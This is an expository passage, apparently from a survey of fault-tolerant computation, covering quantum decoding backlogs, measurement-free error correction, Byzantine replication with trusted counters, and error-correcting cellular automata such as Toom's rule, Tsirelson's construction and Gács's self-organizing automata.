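A controller that computes without error still chooses the wrong correction sometimes. If two bits flip in the three-bit code, they produce the same syndrome as a flip of the third bit alone, so a perfect computer will flip that bit too. The threshold calculation already counts such failures, but its simplest form leaves out arithmetic mistakes the controller makes when processing a syndrome.

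The need to reach every qubit is mainly an engineering problem. Pattison, Haah and Preskill (2026), in *Fault-tolerant quantum processor with minimal external control*, point out that an ordinary chip has tens of billions of transistors but only hundreds to thousands of external wires. In today's solid-state quantum processors, every qubit has its own control line.

### The decoding backlog

A superconducting machine produces a round of syndromes about every microsecond, and a trapped-ion or neutral-atom machine does so every few milliseconds, according to *TCBP-JOBS* (2026), a paper on decoding with graphics processors. If the decoder processes rounds more slowly than the machine produces them, syndromes pile up.

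*Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) explains that the machine must keep correcting errors while the decoder catches up, because the data qubits keep decaying. The machine therefore keeps producing syndromes, and *FPGA-tailored algorithms for real-time decoding of quantum LDPC codes* (2025) notes that the decoder has to process those too.

Let $f$ be the rate at which syndromes arrive divided by the rate at which the decoder processes them. Data that took time $D$ to produce takes $fD$ to decode. While the machine waits at a T gate for the decoder to finish, it produces more data for a time $fD$. Decoding that data, which must happen before the next T gate, takes $f^2D$. If we ignore the time between gates, the wait at the $k$-th T gate is $f^kD$. The same factor of $f^k$ appears in *NISQ+* (2020), an early argument for building decoders in fast hardware.

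Suppose that the decoder is only 10% too slow, so $f=1.1$, and that $D$ is one microsecond.

| T gate | Wait before it |
|---|---|
| 100th | 0.014 seconds |
| 200th | 3 minutes |
| 300th | 1 month |
| 400th | 1,100 years |

This problem affects only computations that have to wait for the decoder. *Machine Learning Approaches to Decoding Topological Quantum Codes* (2026) explains that if a machine just stores data, or uses only Clifford gates, slow decoding mostly delays the processing of the results.

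Larger codes take longer to decode, so a decoder that keeps up with a small machine may fall behind on a big one. *Parallel window decoding enables scalable fault tolerant quantum computation* (2022) warned that every decoder then known would eventually build up a backlog. It proposed cutting the stream of syndromes into windows and decoding many of them at once, so that adding processors raises the decoding rate. Decoding a larger code still slows the computation, but only polynomially in the code's size.

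Hardware can now meet the one-microsecond limit, at least on small codes. *Demonstrating real-time and low-latency quantum error correction with superconducting qubits* (2024) reports a decoder on a reconfigurable chip that averaged 0.44 microseconds per round over 5 rounds and 0.79 over 25. The time per round was still rising, but the chip was running at less than half the clock speed it could reach. A single slow decode holds up every operation that depends on it, so *TCBP-JOBS* treats the slowest cases as being as important as the average.

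### An exact controller with less time to think

Theorists have greatly weakened the assumption about speed. Nguyen and Pattison (2025) trace the steps in *Quantum fault tolerance with constant-space and logarithmic-time overheads*. In 2013 Gottesman studied machines that need only a constant number of physical qubits per logical qubit, however large the computation. He assumed a large, error-free classical computer whose running time was not counted. Fawzi, Grospellier and Leverrier later limited the classical computing time to a power of the logarithm of the computation's size.

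Nguyen and Pattison limit the noiseless classical computation after each quantum step to a circuit of constant depth. The circuit reads the measurement record and a classical register, and its output bits control the next quantum step. The number of physical qubits is still a constant multiple of the number of logical qubits. The computation takes longer by a factor slightly above the logarithm of the ratio of its size to the target error.

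The decoder has too little time to do much at each step. The construction uses codes whose decoders can work on different parts of a block in parallel and tolerate errors in the syndrome itself. If each classical gate reads a bounded number of bits, each output of a fixed-depth circuit also depends on a bounded number of bits. No part of the controller then needs data from the whole machine within one step, although the register allows longer calculations to continue across many steps.

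All three results still require the classical computer to make no errors. Nguyen and Pattison defend this by calling classical computation "practically perfect" with current technology. Chu's figure for ordinary components, a failure rate below $10^{-17}$, supports them. If that is the chance of a fault in one operation, a decoder could perform ten million operations for each logical gate and still cause at most one error in $10^{10}$ gates, which is about what the most valuable quantum algorithms can tolerate. A controller that performs far more operations per gate would need some redundancy, such as error-correcting memory, but engineers already know how to add that.

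### Correction logic built from noisy gates

In 1997, Aharonov and Ben-Or proved a threshold theorem for a machine that makes no measurements and uses no classical computer until the computation is over. They published it in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*. Peter Shor's earlier scheme had relied heavily on noiseless measurements and noiseless classical computation. The full version, *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*, gives two reasons for avoiding both during the computation. Aharonov and Ben-Or wanted to know whether a quantum computer could be made fault-tolerant using only its own operations, and some hardware proposed then, such as computers based on nuclear magnetic resonance, made measurement during a computation very hard.

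An ordinary controller looks up the syndrome in a table and flips the qubits listed as wrong. A code block has a fixed number of qubits, $m$, so the table has a fixed size, and a fixed circuit of quantum gates can do the same job. Controlled-NOT gates, which flip one qubit if another is 1, write the syndrome into ancillas. More gates compute from the syndrome whether a given data qubit is wrong, and a final controlled gate flips it if so. The machine then discards the ancillas.

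These gates are as likely to fail as any others. If the machine calculated the syndrome once and used the result for the whole block, a single fault could make it flip many qubits that had no error. Aharonov and Ben-Or's circuit calculates the syndrome $m$ times, once for each qubit in the block, and uses each result to correct only that qubit, so a fault in one calculation can corrupt at most one data qubit.

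Errors can stay bounded even when the correction stages are themselves faulty. Suppose a code can correct $d$ errors, and at most $d/2$ faults strike a block during any one stage, whether the stage computes or corrects. A block that starts with at most $d/2$ wrong qubits has at most $d$ after a computing stage. The next correction stage repairs all of those, and its own faults leave at most $d/2$ wrong qubits, the same limit as at the start.

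Sometimes more than $d/2$ faults occur, and a block of fixed size cannot make this arbitrarily rare. Aharonov and Ben-Or therefore applied concatenation to the correction circuit as well as to the data. At the second level, the gates that calculate the syndrome are themselves encoded, with first-level correction running inside them. The correcting logic becomes more reliable at each level, just as the data does, and the proof never needs a gate that is better than the physical ones.

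For this to work, the code has to meet two conditions. The correction circuit must use only gates that the code can itself encode, so that the next level can be built the same way. Correction must also turn any state into a valid codeword, even if it is the wrong one. The level above can repair a wrong codeword, because it counts as one faulty qubit there, but a state that isn't a codeword has no meaning at that level. The circuit therefore keeps a spare encoded 0 and swaps it in when the syndrome indicates more errors than the code can correct.

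The repeated calculations use many ancillas. Preparing one encoded 0 in a block of $m$ qubits takes $2m^3$ of them, or 686 for a block of seven, before any concatenation. The size and running time of the computation grow by factors that are powers of logarithms. Aharonov and Ben-Or estimated the threshold at about $10^{-6}$, far below the 0.1% that later proofs reached with the help of a controller. Much of that gap probably comes from the early proof methods, given Gottesman's view that doing without a controller makes little difference.

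The machine still needs fresh ancillas and a common clock, and at the end someone has to measure many copies of each output bit and take the majority value. None of the gates depends on a measurement, so their schedule can be fixed in advance, but in most hardware an outside computer still has to apply them by sending the right pulse to every qubit at every step.

### A chip with fewer than twenty control wires

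In November 2026, Pattison and colleagues proposed a chip that removes most of this outside control. Its gates stay in fixed places, and the qubits move past them.

The encoded blocks travel around a ring of positions called stations. The chip repeats the same three layers of gates. The first two layers swap neighbouring qubits, which moves every block one station forward. The third applies whatever gate the manufacturer placed at each station. A correction circuit that would take a thousand time steps on a stationary block becomes a row of a thousand stations, and each block is corrected as it moves along the row. The correction method is Aharonov and Ben-Or's, which uses no measurements.

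The user runs a program by controlling the blocks' routes. Each kind of logical gate sits on a side track. A control bit that arrives at the right moment sends a passing block onto that track, through the gate, and back. The simplest version needs 18 external wires, each attached to a single qubit, however large the chip is.

Each instruction bit arrives on one unprotected qubit, so it is wrong with a probability proportional to the physical error rate. Coding on the chip can't prevent this, because the error occurs before the coding starts. The user therefore adds redundancy to the instructions before sending them. The chip encodes each bit as soon as it arrives to protect it from further errors, then uses protected gates to recover the original instruction from the redundant bits. For results, the chip adds the redundancy and the user's computer decodes it. Another wire carries a regular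 pulse that marks the start of each block of instructions, and the chip corrects errors in this signal by taking a majority vote over many pulses.

Pattison and colleagues proved that this design has a threshold even when all gates, measurements and wires are noisy and the qubits start in an arbitrary state. They still assume a noiseless clock. The user also needs a reliable ordinary computer to prepare the instructions and decode the results, though that computer no longer takes part in each cycle of error correction.

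They expect the chip to tolerate permanently broken qubits as well, because the code can correct errors that keep occurring in one place. But the few qubits attached to the outside wires have to work. The paper does not explicitly prove this tolerance, so it remains an expectation, much like Gács's earlier one about permanent faults in grids of cells.

Calibration may be a bigger obstacle in practice. Today's control systems also tune individual qubits to make up for manufacturing differences and drift. A chip with so few wires would need much more uniform qubits, or some way to tune them one after another through a shared connection.

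The design is also slow because a block may have to travel all the way around the ring to reach the gate it needs. The time for one logical gate is therefore nearly proportional to the number of physical qubits on the chip. Pattison and colleagues describe a faster version that splits the ring into many small ones and moves data between them by teleportation, which transfers a quantum state using shared entanglement and a few classical bits. This reduces the time per gate to a power of a logarithm, but the classical wires and circuits that carry those bits have to be noiseless and instantaneous. Noiseless classical parts would probably raise the threshold too, since a related design by Selub, Bhardwaj and Lake that decodes with a noiseless local automaton tolerates much more quantum noise.

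### Experiments without measurement

The sixteen-ion experiment described earlier ran Grover's algorithm on three logical qubits to search for two marked items among eight. *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* reports that it found one of them in 40% of runs. A classical computer that checks one item and, if that fails, guesses another succeeds 46% of the time. The two right answers still stood out clearly from the six wrong ones, and the Innsbruck group's announcement, *Quantum computing without interruptions* (2026), presents the experiment as a proof of concept. In simulations, the success rate rose to 52% with slightly better two-qubit gates and to 67% with qubits that kept their superpositions for longer. Other ion-trap experiments have already achieved both improvements.

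The codes in that experiment could detect a single error but not correct it, so the experimenters had to discard runs in which they found an error. In a test of one encoded gate, they kept only 10% of the runs. Discarding runs would not work for a long computation, because fewer runs survive with each added step.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending coherence time beyond break-even point using only drives and dissipation*, went further by correcting errors repeatedly, without any measurement or decision. They stored a qubit in a microwave cavity, representing 0 as a superposition of zero and four photons, and 1 as two photons. The most common error is the loss of one photon, which leaves an odd number. Every 220 microseconds, a fixed pulse restored the photon number if it was odd and excited an ancilla to record the error. A second pulse moved that excitation to another ancilla,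 further from the cavity, which the experimenters could reset without disturbing the data.

The stored qubit lasted 1,627 microseconds, compared with 629 for the same code without correction. The best unencoded qubit in the device lasted 1,565, so the net gain was 4%. Correcting more often would catch more photon losses before a second one occurred, but each round adds errors, mostly because the ancillas are short-lived. Rahman, Girvin and Weiss (2026), in *A measurement-free quantum error correction protocol for superconducting cavities*, propose a three-cavity scheme and calculate that it would extend the lifetime by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. Both results are for storage, not computation.

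The two experiments removed the step in which a classical computer reads a result and decides what to do next, but outside classical equipment still carried out the plan, generating every pulse and keeping time.

### What a small exact part is worth

In distributed computing, we can calculate exactly how much redundancy a small error-free part saves. Suppose a bank keeps its accounts on several computers, called replicas, which must process the same payments in the same order. Up to $f$ of the replicas may be faulty. A faulty replica can send anything, including contradictory messages to different replicas. Such faults are called Byzantine. Messages may also be slow, so nobody can tell a silent replica from a delayed one.

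If no part is guaranteed to be free of error, the bank needs at least $3f+1$ replicas to tolerate $f$ faulty ones. With $n$ replicas, a decision cannot wait for more than $n-f$ votes, because the other $f$ may never arrive. Any two groups of $n-f$ replicas share at least $n-2f$ members. If all the shared members were faulty, they could vote for one order of payments in the first group and a different order in the second, and both decisions would go through. At least one shared member must be working correctly, so $n-2f\ge f+1$, which gives $n\ge 3f+1$.

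With three replicas and one fault, for example, two votes have to be enough to decide. Call the replicas A, B and C, and suppose B is faulty. B tells A that payment X comes first and tells C that payment Y comes first. A then has two votes for X, counting its own, and C has two votes for Y. With four replicas, each decision needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two replicas, and only one of those can be faulty.

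Each replica can be given a tamper-proof counter that attaches the next number in sequence to each outgoing message and signs the two together, never using a number twice. The other replicas accept messages only in numerical order, with no gaps. B can still stay silent or send nonsense, but if it votes for X in message 7, it cannot produce another message 7 that votes for Y.

Two groups then need only one member in common, even a faulty one, because it cannot give the groups different votes. The condition becomes $n-2f\ge 1$, or $n\ge 2f+1$. To survive ten faulty replicas, the bank needs 21 computers instead of 31. It would also need 21 if faulty replicas could only crash.

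The counter needs no information about payments, so it can be far simpler than the computer it sits in. But it has to work in every replica, including the ones an attacker controls, and it must never go backwards. If a restart set B's counter back to 6, B could sign a second message numbered 7, and three replicas would no longer be enough.

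## How can a grid of unreliable cells remember a bit?

A tamper-proof counter is valuable because it never fails. A grid of identical cells has no such part, since any cell may fail at any moment, but it can still remember a bit if its cells follow the right rule.

In a cellular automaton, every cell is in one of a few states, and all the cells update together. The same rule determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of its neighbours. If the states are 0 and 1, the natural way to store a bit is to set every cell to that bit's value. The automaton is noisy if, at each step, every cell has at least a small probability of ending up in any of its states, whatever the rule prescribes.

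### What it means to forget

A noisy automaton is ergodic if the probability of each local pattern settles to the same value from every possible start, so that the automaton eventually loses all information about its starting state. A grid that keeps a bit forever cannot be ergodic, because an all-0 start and an all-1 start must keep producing different statistics. Gács's test for whether a grid keeps its bit is that at every time, each cell should still have its starting value with a probability above, say, two thirds.

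Every finite noisy grid eventually fails this test, because enough faults will coincide to turn all the 0s into 1s. If the infinite version of an automaton is ergodic, the finite versions lose the bit within a time that does not depend on their size, so adding cells does not help. In Toom's non-ergodic examples, the time before the bit is lost grows exponentially with the size of the grid.

In the 1970s, Andrei Toom used a family of two-dimensional rules to refute the conjecture that all noisy automata are ergodic. Mathematicians had taken the conjecture seriously for some years.

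### Why voting among all the neighbours fails

The obvious repair rule, in which each cell takes the majority value in its neighbourhood, fails on a line, where the neighbourhood is the cell and its two neighbours. Suppose every cell should be 0, and noise has produced a run of ten 1s. The cell at each end of the run has one neighbour that is also 1, so the majority is 1 and the cell stays wrong. The rule leaves the whole run unchanged, and noise moves each end left or right at random. The run eventually shrinks to nothing, but the expected time is infinite, and new runs keep forming in the meantime. Lawrence Gray proved in 1987 that this rule is ergodic, which means the line eventually loses all information about its starting state.

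On a flat grid, a cell can take a majority vote among itself and its neighbours to the north, south, east and west. *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (Swart, Szabó and Toninelli, 2022) gives the simplest patch of errors that this vote cannot remove, a two-by-two block of wrong cells. Each cell in the block has two wrong neighbours, so the wrong value gets three of the five votes. Larger squares survive for the same reason.

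Noise that favours neither state does wear these squares down. According to Gács, simulations and informal arguments suggest that a square $n$ cells wide disappears in about $n^2$ steps, so its edges move inward at a speed of about $1/n$. But real components are unlikely to be perfectly balanced. If faults produce 1s more often than 0s, they push the edges of a patch of 1s outward at a speed that does not depend on its size, so a large enough patch grows. Noise eventually creates such a patch somewhere, and it takes over the grid. Nobody has proved whether the five-cell vote remembers a bit under small, perfectly balanced noise, although simulations by Swart and colleagues suggest that it does.

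The underlying problem is symmetry. If we turn a straight boundary between 0s and 1s by 180 degrees and swap the 0s and 1s, we get the same picture back. A majority vote treats 0s and 1s alike, and this neighbourhood looks the same after a half turn, so the vote moves the boundary in neither direction. The boundary stays where it is until noise moves it.

### Toom's rule

Under Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours, ignoring the other two. Three other Russian mathematicians had simulated the rule on a computer in 1969. Toom heard about their work at a seminar and found a way to prove that the rule works.

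The diagram below shows how the rule changes a three-by-three patch of wrong cells when no further faults occur. Wrong cells are marked #, and north is up.

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4   step 5
# # #    # # .    # . .    . . .    . . .    . . .
# # #    # # #    # # .    # . .    . . .    . . .
# # #    # # #    # # #    # # .    # . .    . . .
```

At the first step, the cell in the north-east corner has correct neighbours to its north and east, and they outvote it. Every other wrong cell has a wrong neighbour on at least one of those sides and stays wrong. No correct cell turns wrong, because none has wrong neighbours both to the north and to the east. Once the corner is corrected, the cells to its west and south can be outvoted in the same way, and the patch shrinks diagonally until it is gone.

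The same thing happens to any finite patch, whatever its shape. Write $(x,y)$ for the cell $x$ places east and $y$ places north of some origin, and enclose the patch in the triangle

$$x\ge a,\qquad y\ge b,\qquad x+y\le a+b+c.$$

Each side of the triangle behaves in a simple way.

- West of the line $x=a$, a cell and its northern neighbour are both correct, so they win the vote. Errors never spread west.
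- South of the line $y=b$, a cell and its eastern neighbour are both correct. Errors never spread south.
- On the sloping side, where $x+y=a+b+c$, a cell's northern and eastern neighbours both lie outside the triangle and are correct. Every wrong cell on this side is corrected by their votes.

So two sides stay put and the third moves inward by one at each step, which removes the patch after at most $c+1$ steps. For an $n\times n$ square, $c=2(n-1)$, so the rule needs $2n-1$ steps, which is five for the example above and 199 for a square 100 cells wide. Since the rule treats 0s and 1s alike, it removes patches of wrong 0s just as fast.

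Rare faults can delay the sloping side in places, but they only lower its average speed. That speed does not depend on the size of the patch, so a weak bias in the noise cannot stop even a large patch from shrinking. In one of Gács's simulations, a patch of 1s still shrinks when 4% of updates are faulty and every fault produces a 1.

### A test for other rules

Toom called a rule an eroder if, without noise, it removes every finite patch of wrong cells. He found a test for eroders that works on any monotone two-state rule, such as a majority vote. A rule is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary rule is an eroder, even when the cells form a line.

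Suppose the correct state is 0. A null set is a set of neighbours that, if all are 0, make the new state 0 whatever the other neighbours are. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them, which for two points is the line segment between them. Toom's criterion is that a monotone rule is an eroder exactly when the convex hulls of its null sets have no point in common.

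In Toom's rule, the voters are at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and any two of them decide the vote. The smallest null sets are therefore the three pairs

$$\{(0,0),(1,0)\},\qquad \{(0,0),(0,1)\},\qquad \{(1,0),(0,1)\}.$$

(Gács's memoir mistakenly prints $(1,1)$ instead of $(0,1)$ in the last pair; cell $(1,1)$ has no vote.) The hulls are the three sides of a triangle. Any two sides meet at a corner, but no point lies on all three, so the rule is an eroder.

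In the five-cell vote, any three voters form a null set. The three include either the central cell or two cells on opposite sides of it, and the segment between those two passes through the centre. The central cell therefore belongs to every hull, so the rule is not an eroder. The common point does not have to be a cell. If a rule's smallest null sets are the two pairs of opposite corners of a unit square, the hulls cross at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and that rule also leaves some patches in place forever.

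### The stability theorem

The criterion describes a grid with no noise after the start. Toom's stability theorem extends it to a grid with continual faults. Call one cell at one time step a place. The theorem assumes that, for any finite set $S$ of places,

$$\Pr(\text{every place in } S \text{ is faulty})\le \varepsilon^{|S|},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of places in the set. If a monotone rule is an eroder and the grid starts with every cell at 0, then each cell is wrong at each later time with probability at most $h(\varepsilon)$, a bound that does not depend on the time and goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. If the rule is not an eroder, faults that always produce 1s will eventually fill the grid with 1s, however rare they are.

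The theorem covers biased noise because its condition limits where faults occur, not what a faulty cell does. For a monotone rule, the worst a fault can do to a grid of 0s is produce a 1, so the proof can assume that every fault does this. The same argument applies to a stored 1 with the states swapped. Toom's rule therefore keeps either value, even if every fault produces the same one.

The condition allows correlated faults, as long as large bursts are extremely rare. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the probability that a power dip spoils a particular thousand cells at once must be at most $10^{-2000}$.

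### The proof, and how much noise it allows

The proof works backward from a wrong cell. If the cell was not itself faulty, at least two of its three voters were wrong one step earlier. Each of those voters was either faulty or had at least two wrong voters of its own, and so on back to the original faults. In *A new version of Toom's proof*, Gács (2021) selects a connected tree of causes from this history, which he calls an explanation tree.

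A patch of errors shrinks over time, so its causes spread out as we trace them back, and a longer history is also wider. This history forms a tree whose branches can end only at faults. Gács proves that a tree containing $n$ faults has at most $4(n-1)$ links, so a large tree needs many faults and is therefore very unlikely.

The remaining step is to count the trees. If each place has at most $r$ possible links to others, there are at most $2r(2r^2)^{4(n-1)}$ trees with $n$ faults, and each has probability at most $\varepsilon^n$. Adding these up gives

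$$\Pr(\text{cell is wrong})\le 2r\varepsilon\,\bigl(1+q+q^2+\cdots\bigr),\qquad q=16r^8\varepsilon.$$

If $q$ is below one half, the sum is less than $4r\varepsilon$. Gács applies this to a three-dimensional computer built on Toom's rule, for which $r=24$. A cell is then wrong with probability at most $96\varepsilon$, provided $\varepsilon$ is below about $3\times10^{-13}$.

The real tolerance is far higher. Gács gives about 0.06 from simulations of Toom's rule, and Swart and colleagues estimate 0.053 for noise that always pushes the same way. In 2022, Swart and colleagues proved that the rule tolerates a fault rate of $3^{-21}$, or about one in ten billion. Hartarsky and Szabó (2022), in *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours*, raised the proven rate to about three in a million, and Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2025), in *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours*, raised it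 to one in 12,000. That is about 640 times below the 0.053 estimate. Hartarsky and Szabó also sketch a proof that the limit is below 0.2452.

### From a memory to a computer

Gács and Reif (1988), in *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array*, use Toom's rule to protect a whole computation. They start with a one-dimensional automaton, a row of cells that would compute correctly if nothing failed. Some such automata can run any program. They replace each cell with a flat sheet of cells that all hold the same symbol, and stack the sheets in the order of the row.

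At each step, every cell first takes Toom's majority vote within its own sheet. It then applies the original automaton's rule, using the cells at the same position in the sheets in front and behind. The sheets replace von Neumann's bundles of wires, and Toom's vote replaces the restoring organ without needing shuffling or long connections.

The second half of the step, the computation, can spread an error to neighbouring sheets, but only at the same position within them. Viewed through the loaf from one end, all the errors appear on a single sheet and can be enclosed in a triangle. The vote shrinks this triangle by one cell, and the computation does not enlarge it. The errors may spread along the loaf for a while, but the prism containing them keeps narrowing and soon vanishes.

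If the original computation uses $S$ cells for $T$ steps, a sheet whose width is proportional to $\log(ST)$ is enough, because the probability that errors take over a sheet falls exponentially with its width, and there are about $ST$ occasions for this to happen. The number of copies of each symbol is therefore proportional to $\log^2(ST)$. For a million cells and a trillion steps, $\log_2(ST)$ is about 60, and its square is about 3,600. Von Neumann's bundles need a number of copies proportional only to $\log(ST)$, but his scheme allows wires between any two components.

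The new machine takes one step for each step of the original, and its code is plain repetition, so nothing has to be decoded. A user who reads a single cell of the answer still gets a wrong symbol with probability proportional to $\varepsilon$, as with von Neumann's last gate.

Gács's explicit bound for sheets of finite width is much weaker than the one for infinite sheets. It improves with width only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $2\times10^{-37}$. This threshold is probably so small because the proof counts trees crudely, since the rule tolerates much more noise in simulations.

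Heat from error correction limits this design too. Every cell needs its own path for removing that heat, so Gács concludes that nobody could build a three-dimensional machine of this kind to arbitrary size. For one long computation, however, the heat crossing each unit of the machine's outer surface rises only in proportion to $\log(ST)$, because the machine gets longer much faster than it gets thicker.

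### Other rules that remember

For decades, Toom's rule was almost the only simple example of such a memory. Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* that many more exist. They proved that if all the cells update together, a majority vote among an odd number of cells in a three-by-three block remembers a bit if and only if the pattern of voting cells changes when rotated by 180 degrees. In simulations, one five-cell example tolerates 26% unbiased noise, compared with 14% for Toom's rule. Noise here sets a cell at random, so half of these events do no harm. When the noise always pushes cells the same way, that example tolerates about 5%, no better than Toom's rule.

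They also trained small neural networks to act as update rules. Out of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced a rule that preserves the bit, and none of the 37 is a majority vote. One of them works only with noise. Without noise, small islands of the wrong state can stay in place forever, but moderate noise that favours the right state breaks them up.

*Squeezing codes* (Lake and Ro, 2025) removes errors by squeezing them until they vanish. In its R rule, a cell becomes 1 at even steps only if it and its northern and southern neighbours are all 1. At odd steps, it becomes 1 if it or its eastern or western neighbour is 1. A patch of 1s loses its top and bottom rows at each even step and gets wider at each odd step, so a ten-by-ten patch is gone after its fifth even step. Patches of 0s get taller and thinner until they vanish too.

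*Brownian ratchets and pumps universally simulate many-body active dynamics* (2026) describes a model of a physical system that carries out Toom's rule. In simulations, the system is a good memory at some settings. At others, enlarging the grid increases the memory time only up to a certain size, beyond which the memory time falls to a fixed level. *Autonomous Quantum Memories from Classical Stochastic Processes* (2026) uses a version of Toom's rule to correct errors in a four-dimensional quantum code. Below a threshold, the chance of losing the stored information in each round falls exponentially with the width of the code.

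### What the grid still needs

Toom's rule needs a correct start because it preserves an all-1 grid as well as an all-0 grid, so it cannot repair a bit that someone stored wrongly. A few scattered errors at the start are harmless because we can count them as faults in an imaginary earlier step. But Lake and Ro note that, on a finite grid whose opposite edges are joined, Toom's rule sometimes turns a random mixture of 0s and 1s into stripes that wrap around the grid and persist. The three-dimensional computer also needs its entire input written correctly across every sheet, apart from scattered errors.

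**A common clock.** Simultaneous updating requires a signal that reaches every cell at once and never fails, as Lake and Ro note. Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule can still remember a bit without this signal, when each cell updates at its own random times. Chakraborty and Lee (2026), in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, proved the same for the R rule, even if one of its two kinds of update happens up to about 1.6 times as often as the other. However, the rules tolerate less noise without a common clock. In Lake and Ro's simulations, the R rule's tolerance falls from about 15% to 3%. Another of their rules, T, tolerates small timing errors but breaks down even without noise if fewer than about 38% of the cells update at each step.

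The three-dimensional computer needs the clock, because a cell that runs ahead would combine its neighbours' symbols from different stages of the computation. *Self-stabilizing synchronization in 3 dimensions* (Cook, Gács and Winfree, 2008) describes a simple remedy for networks in general, in which each cell tracks which neighbours are a step ahead or behind. But faults can corrupt those records too, and the only reliable automata then known to work without a clock were far more complex.

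The cells must all follow one unchanging rule, so faults must be transient. A permanently broken cell violates the noise condition, because the chance that it is faulty for $k$ steps in a row does not shrink like $\varepsilon^k$. The exact choice of rule matters less. Pajouheshgar and colleagues changed random entries in the 512-entry tables that define three of their rules, and a rule became more likely than not to lose its ability to shrink patches only after about 50 changes. However, they made the same changes to every cell and tested the rules without noise.

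Cells that follow different rules may cancel out one another's effects. Swart and colleagues conjecture that the grid loses the bit if each cell, at each step, applies the north-east, north-west, south-west or south-east version of Toom's rule, chosen at random with equal probability. In 2025 they proved that a random mixture of three votes on a triangular grid preserves the bit. Only the first mixture looks the same after a half turn, which fits the result for single votes.

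**This method needs two dimensions to remember a bit and three to compute.** On a line, a monotone two-state rule moves each kind of boundary between 0s and 1s at a fixed speed. To erase a patch of 1s, the rule must move the patch's left boundary right faster than its right boundary, so that the left one catches up. A patch of 0s has the two kinds of boundary swapped, so erasing it requires the opposite kind to be faster. No rule can do both, so a one-dimensional memory needs cells with more complex states and rules.

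## Did Gács build a computer with no trusted part?

Gács came close to a design with no trusted part. He proved that a line of identical cells can carry out any computation reliably even though every cell may fail at any moment, with no error-free controller, outside schedule or common clock. But the proof assumes that a fault never changes the rule a cell follows. Much of the construction depends on this assumption, because Gács protected the machine's program by making it part of the rule.

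### The positive rates conjecture

Toom's rule needs two dimensions, and specialists came to expect that no one-dimensional rule could retain information despite noise. The positive rates conjecture is that every noisy one-dimensional automaton is ergodic, meaning that it eventually loses all information about its initial state. The name comes from models in which cells update at random times and noise gives every possible change of state a positive rate.

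There were good reasons to believe it. Gray (1982) proved in *The Positive Rates Problem for Attractive Nearest Neighbor Spin Systems on ℤ* that a line of two-state cells eventually loses all information about its initial state if each cell responds only to its two nearest neighbours and always tends to copy them, or always tends to differ from them. Physics gave another reason, since a one-dimensional chain of magnets in thermal equilibrium has no phase transition and so cannot stay magnetised in one direction the way a two-dimensional sheet can.

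The geometry of a line also made error correction look hopeless. A cell at the end of a run of 1s in a line of 0s has the same neighbors whether the 1s or the 0s are the error, and a run has no corners for a rule like Toom's to erode.

In 1978 Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin found a two-state rule that erases every finite run of wrong cells, whether 0s or 1s, when there is no noise. It can do this because it is not monotone. However, Kihong Park showed in 1996 that the rule fails under strongly biased noise.

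None of this ruled out a more complicated machine. Gács points out that Gray's theorem and the argument from equilibrium physics don't apply to his automaton, because it is neither monotone nor reversible (its statistics look different if time runs backwards).

### Tsirelson's line of voting and swapping cells

Before Gács, the mathematician Boris Tsirelson had designed a line of cells that preserves a bit, although the cells do not all follow the same rule. *A local automaton for the 2D toric code* (Balasubramanian, Davydova and Lake, 2024) explains the design and gives a short modern proof for a slightly modified version.

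At each step, a cell keeps its bit, swaps bits with a neighbour, or joins two neighbours in a majority vote whose result all three store. The scheme breaks up large groups of errors before voting on them. In this example with nine cells, the correct value is 0.

```
start                  000 101 000
vote within threes     000 111 000
swap to redistribute   010 010 010
vote within threes     000 000 000
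```

The first vote leaves all three cells in the middle block wrong, because two of them were wrong already. The swaps then give each new block one bit from each old block, so the three errors end up in different blocks and the next vote removes them all.

To handle larger groups of errors, Tsirelson applied the same procedure to whole blocks. A swap of two bits becomes a swap of two blocks of three, with votes inside the blocks to stop errors from building up during the swap. The operations on blocks of three then serve as parts for operations on blocks of nine, and so on. A line of $L=3^n$ cells uses $n$ levels.

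Suppose every cell starts with the same bit, and the line goes through $T$ rounds of the full procedure. To read the answer, a reliable reader takes the majority in each block of three, then the majority of those results in threes, and so on up to a single bit. If the fault rate is low enough, the chance that this bit is wrong is at most

$$T\exp(-\alpha L^\beta),\qquad \beta=\log_3 2\approx 0.63,$$

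where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that depends on the fault rate.

For $L=27$, there are three levels, and $L^\beta=2^3=8$. This is the smallest number of wrong bits that can make the reader's final answer wrong, because it takes two wrong bits to spoil a block of three, two spoiled blocks of three to spoil a block of nine, and two spoiled blocks of nine to spoil the whole line. In the proof by Balasubramanian and colleagues, the chance that faults in the stored bits cause a failure within $T$ rounds is at most $T(Ap)^8$, where $p$ is the fault rate and $A$ is a constant. If $Ap$ is 0.1, this bound is $10^{-8}$ per round. With 81 cells, the exponent is 16 and the bound is $10^{-16}$ per round, so tripling the length of the line squares the bound.

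The threshold is not especially low. In simulations, the memory survives if noise sets fewer than about 1.4% of the bits to random values at each step, or fewer than about 0.65% if it always sets them to the wrong value.

But each cell must vote and swap at the right steps, and with the right cells. One round on a line of $3^n$ cells takes $6^n$ steps, or 216 steps for 27 cells, and what a cell should do depends on both its position and the step. The theorem assumes that noise never affects this schedule. So every cell needs an error-free list of instructions, which gets longer as the line does, and an error-free clock to time them.

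### How Gács put the schedule inside the cells

Also in 1978, Georgii Kurdyumov outlined a line of cells that would organise themselves into a hierarchy, but he never supplied the details. Gács worked them out in a 1986 paper and proved a stronger result in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2001).

The basic unit is a colony, a row of $Q$ neighbouring cells that together act as one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. The cells of the second automaton also form colonies, which act as the cells of a third, and so on. An infinite line of cells has infinitely many levels.

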